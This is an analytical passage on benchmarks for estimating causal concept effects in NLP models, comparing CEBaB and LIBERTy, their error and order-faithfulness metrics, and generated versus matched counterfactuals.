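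The method tested was to ask the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. Their answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the learned weights. The same questions put to the original models, before fine-tuning, gave correlations of 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos can't explain the result. When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

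The same trained models could also test rewriting or matching, but the test would be easy because changing a ceiling height only changes one detail in a list. The hard cases are concepts such as tone, which run through the whole text. Training a model to respond to tone in a known way would make a more useful test, but the response would be harder to verify.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

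CEBaB and LIBERTy score a method by how far its estimates lie from the reference effects. Suppose a sentiment model outputs probabilities for negative, neutral and positive, and making the food bad changes them by $e = (0.5, 0, -0.5)$. If a method estimates the effect as $\hat e$, Abraham and colleagues measure the gap in three ways:

$$\lVert e - \hat e \rVert, \qquad 1 - \frac{e \cdot \hat e}{\lVert e \rVert \lVert \hat e \rVert}, \qquad \big|\, \lVert e \rVert - \lVert \hat e \rVert \,\big|$$

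The straight-line distance reflects both direction and size. The cosine distance reflects only direction, and the norm difference only size. The *error distance* is the mean of the three, averaged over texts and changes:

| Estimate | Straight-line | Cosine | Norm difference | Error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| (0.25, 0, −0.25), half the true size | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
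| (−0.5, 0, 0.5), the reverse | 1.41 | 2 | 0 | 1.14 |

The cosine distance gives tiny effects as much weight as large ones. If a concept barely changes a model's output, a method can get the effect's size right and still score badly because its direction is mostly noise.

Many users only want to know which concept matters more. For this, Gat and colleagues introduced *order-faithfulness*, the requirement that a method rank two changes in the same order as their true effects. Toker and colleagues turned it into a score. Say that making the service bad has a true effect of (0.2, 0.1, −0.3), and a method estimates (0.15, 0.05, −0.2). For food, take the method's estimate to be the first one in the table. Subtracting service from food gives

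- true difference: (0.3, −0.1, −0.2)
- estimated difference: (0.15, 0.05, −0.2)

The signs agree in two of the three entries, so the score is 0.67. Guessing the signs would give about 0.5 on average. Multiplying all the estimates by ten wouldn't change the score, so it can be used for methods that report importance in arbitrary units. The score also treats a difference of 0.001 like one of 0.5, and an estimated difference of exactly zero counts as wrong whenever the true difference isn't zero.

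### Opposite winners on the two benchmarks

On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals are clearly better than matched texts. Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT edit each review and got an average error of 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. T5, a much smaller model trained on the human edits, had the lowest error, 0.28. The best matching method had an error of 0.52. With ten texts per estimate, the errors fell to between 0.24 and 0.29 for generation and to 0.46 for the best matching method.

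LIBERTy reverses the order. Toker and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the editor, and told it which concepts to keep and which ones the change might affect. The table averages over five models under study:

| Method | Error, all | Order score, all | Error, nurses | Error, medical posts | Error, CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Matching, general sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
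| Matching, vectors of predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Matching, encoder trained on the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

An order score of 0.49 is no better than guessing.

Toker and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference in CEBaB. They argue that people and language models both change as little of the text as they can, so a language model scores well by imitating human editing, whether or not its edit captures the causal effect. In LIBERTy, the reference comes from equations that Gemini has had no access to, while the matches come from texts produced by those same equations.

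### How a reference can favour methods that resemble it

For example, suppose the true effect of a friendly waiter on a model's output is 0.30, partly because the diner would have written more warmly throughout the review. A human editor and ChatGPT both change only the sentence about the waiter, which gives effects of 0.20 and 0.22, while a matched review gives 0.34. ChatGPT's estimate is closer than the match's to the human edit (off by 0.02 rather than 0.14) but further from the true effect (off by 0.08 rather than 0.04). Using the human edit as the reference misses the error that both edits make by leaving the rest of the review unchanged.

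Several results fit this account. T5 is generally far weaker than ChatGPT, but it did better than ChatGPT on CEBaB after training on edits by the same pool of workers. Wu and colleagues' causal proxy models also had lower errors on CEBaB when trained on human edits. In Gat and colleagues' test on tweets, ChatGPT's rewrites had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best of the matching methods. Gat and colleagues caution that a language model, GPT-4, also wrote the references.

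On the tweets, generation's advantage came mainly from estimating the size of small effects more accurately. For one of the two classifiers, using one text per estimate, generation had a straight-line error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the best matching method. Their cosine distances were much closer, at 0.74 and 0.84, where 1 would mean unrelated directions. Editing a tweet hardly changes the classifier's output, whoever edits it, while substituting a different tweet on a different subject can change it a lot.

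LIBERTy has its own bias in favour of matching. The 500 candidate texts come from the same equations and GPT-4o prompts as the references, with personas and templates made in the same way. GPT-4o therefore wrote both the matches and the references in full, whereas the edited texts are GPT-4o's prose with changes by Gemini. The best-performing encoder also resembles one of the models under study, as the previous section described. Without that encoder, matching and generation perform much more similarly. On the nurses and CVs, generation has an average error of 0.50, and matching with a general sentence embedding has 0.51. For GPT-4o reading CVs, generation has a lower error than matching with the best-performing encoder (0.43 against 0.50), although its order score is slightly lower (0.60 against 0.65).

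The results on the medical posts account for much of generation's poor average, and they are hard to reconcile with Toker and colleagues' explanation. In the causal graph, sensitivity to light and a blocked nose can each affect headache, but the other five symptoms affect nothing else, so an editor can remove a patient's dizziness without knowing any equations. If ignorance of the mechanism were the main problem, generation should do best on these posts and worst on the nurses, whose gender and race affect their department, licence and seniority. Instead, it did worst on the medical posts and best on the nurses.

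The order scores suggest a more mundane problem. On the medical posts, generation scored 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.31 for GPT-4o, whereas random errors would give about 0.5. Scores this low would require either systematically reversed estimates or many exact ties, which would arise if many edits left the output unchanged. Toker and colleagues average three matches for each estimate, which makes ties rarer, but describe only one generated text. Averaging can't explain the whole gap in error, though, because going from one match to ten on CEBaB lowered the matching methods' error by only 0.06 to 0.13. Reading a few dozen of Gemini's edited posts would probably show what went wrong.

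Human edits are also not always minimal. Abraham and colleagues measured how much of each review the workers changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found peaks at 0.28 and 0.77. Many workers had to rewrite most of the review to reach the goal.

Better instructions made little difference. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs, using three of the five models:

| Prompt | Error | Order score |
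|---|---|---|
| Names only the change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Also lists the concepts to keep fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Lists those and the possible mediators | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Lists all concepts | 0.54 | 0.58 |

They call the third prompt the best and use it everywhere else, but the fourth does slightly better in their own results. They describe the fourth as an instruction to keep everything else fixed, but its printed wording allows changes to linked concepts. A list of mediators doesn't help much without the coefficients. For example, an editor who knows that gender can affect education still doesn't know that this applicant's bachelor's degree should become a master's.

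One more experiment would distinguish between the two explanations. The program already has every value in the counterfactual CV, so a researcher could give them all to Gemini and ask for the edit again. A sharp drop in the error would mean that the missing equations were the problem, while an error still near 0.5 would mean that the benchmark mostly penalizes edited texts for not being generated from scratch by GPT-4o.

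### A theorem about order and its main assumption

Gat and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect generation to rank effects correctly. They call $\tilde x$ an *approximate counterfactual* of a text if the model's output for it is right on average:

$$f(\tilde x) = f(x_{C=c'}) + \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\epsilon] = 0$$

Here $x_{C=c'}$ is the true counterfactual. The average error over a random sample of texts has an expected value of zero, so the expected estimate equals the average concept effect (CaCE). If this holds for two changes, the one with the larger true average effect also has the larger expected estimate.

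The second half of the theorem concerns methods that use only the texts, the model's outputs and the value of the treated concept. For any process that generates texts, Gat and colleagues construct a slightly different one, with an added hidden confounder, and a model for which the order of two effects reverses between the processes. The method has the same data in both cases, so it gives the same ranking and must be wrong in one of them. The career gaps raised the same difficulty, because one table of scores fitted two causal explanations.

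The first half follows almost directly from its assumption, since a method whose errors average zero is unbiased, and unbiased estimates keep their order in expectation. Whether a real editor meets this condition has to be tested, even if its output is called a counterfactual. Suppose the total effect of gender on a model's score is 0.25, nearly all of it through education, and the effect of volunteering is 0.15. An editor that changes only the pronouns would miss the effect through education, so it might estimate 0.05 for gender and 0.15 for volunteering, which reverses their order. A bias that is the same for every concept wouldn't change the ranking, but mediators make a uniform bias unlikely.

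LIBERTy puts the assumption of zero average error in doubt. Because the theorem is about averages, the relevant result is how well each method ranks whole concepts by their average effect across a dataset:

| | Nurses | Medical posts | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Matching, encoder trained on the outcome | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The generation method correctly ranked about 10 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven symptoms. If its errors had averaged zero, they should mostly have cancelled over 932 pairs of texts. Chance can still cause some ranking errors when two effects are close, but the matching method ranked the same symptoms much more accurately. These results do not contradict the theorem, but they imply that Gemini's edits were biased relative to GPT-4o's counterfactuals, by different amounts for different symptoms.

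Matching needs the same assumption, which fails if the matched texts differ from the originals in a confounder.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

With known counterfactuals, Toker and colleagues could also measure how strongly each model reacts to a concept. They add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities and average over texts. For models trained on the simulated data, they compare this with the effect on the label in the equations. These are the results for some concepts in the nurse interviews:

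| | Race | Gender | Age | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the label | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

GPT-4o's sensitivities on the CVs were 0.42 for race, 0.21 for gender and 0.36 for age, below the effects on the label (0.64, 0.37 and 0.91). Toker and colleagues think developers trained GPT-4o and Llama to react less to demographic details.

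The figures don't establish that. Llama responds just as weakly to the nurse's department, licence and seniority, so its low scores are not specific to demographics. GPT-4o was not trained on the simulated data, so it had no training signal for the rule that older nurses face less violence in these equations. In the interviews, GPT-4o is more sensitive to race than any fine-tuned model, and its sensitivity exceeds the effect of race on the label.

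Even that high figure may not reflect sensitivity to race itself. These are total effects, and in the equations race and gender help determine the nurse's department, to which GPT-4o is very sensitive. Before rounding, a change of race shifts the department by 0.67 steps on average, if all changes are equally common. A change of gender shifts it by 0.5, and a change of age doesn't affect it. GPT-4o's sensitivities to the three follow the same order. Similarly, its sensitivities to race, age and gender in the CVs follow the order of how far an average change in each shifts the applicant's education. To measure the direct effect of race, a researcher would change the nurse's race and keep the department and the rest of the job fixed, which is easy to simulate with the benchmark's equations.

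### Simulated text and older models

Toker and colleagues argue that the equations don't have to describe the real world, because the aim is to explain a model's behaviour, and the model's response to a simulated CV is as real as any other. This answers the objection that the causal graphs are crude, but it doesn't show that the method that performs best on these texts would also perform best on real ones. The simulated CVs state things that few applicants would, such as "a 41-year-old Black/African American woman". A concept stated this explicitly is easy for a classifier to label and a search to match. In an ordinary CV, it might show only in a name or a choice of school.

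Thirteen people rated samples of the simulated texts as fluent and coherent. They could find or infer 94% of the concept values overall but only 85% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues think the CV figure may be lower because GPT-4o filters sensitive details. If a CV doesn't reveal the applicant's race, changing the race in the equations can affect the model only through the mediators and incidental differences in wording.

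The comparisons also used old models. Gat and colleagues tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on small classifiers and Llama 2. In LIBERTy, the writer (GPT-4o), the editor (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and the newest models explained all date from 2024. Current models probably make cleaner edits, which could remove much of the error on the medical posts. On the CVs, even a better editor can't infer the coefficient 0.4 from a single personal statement, and would need the equations or enough data to estimate them.
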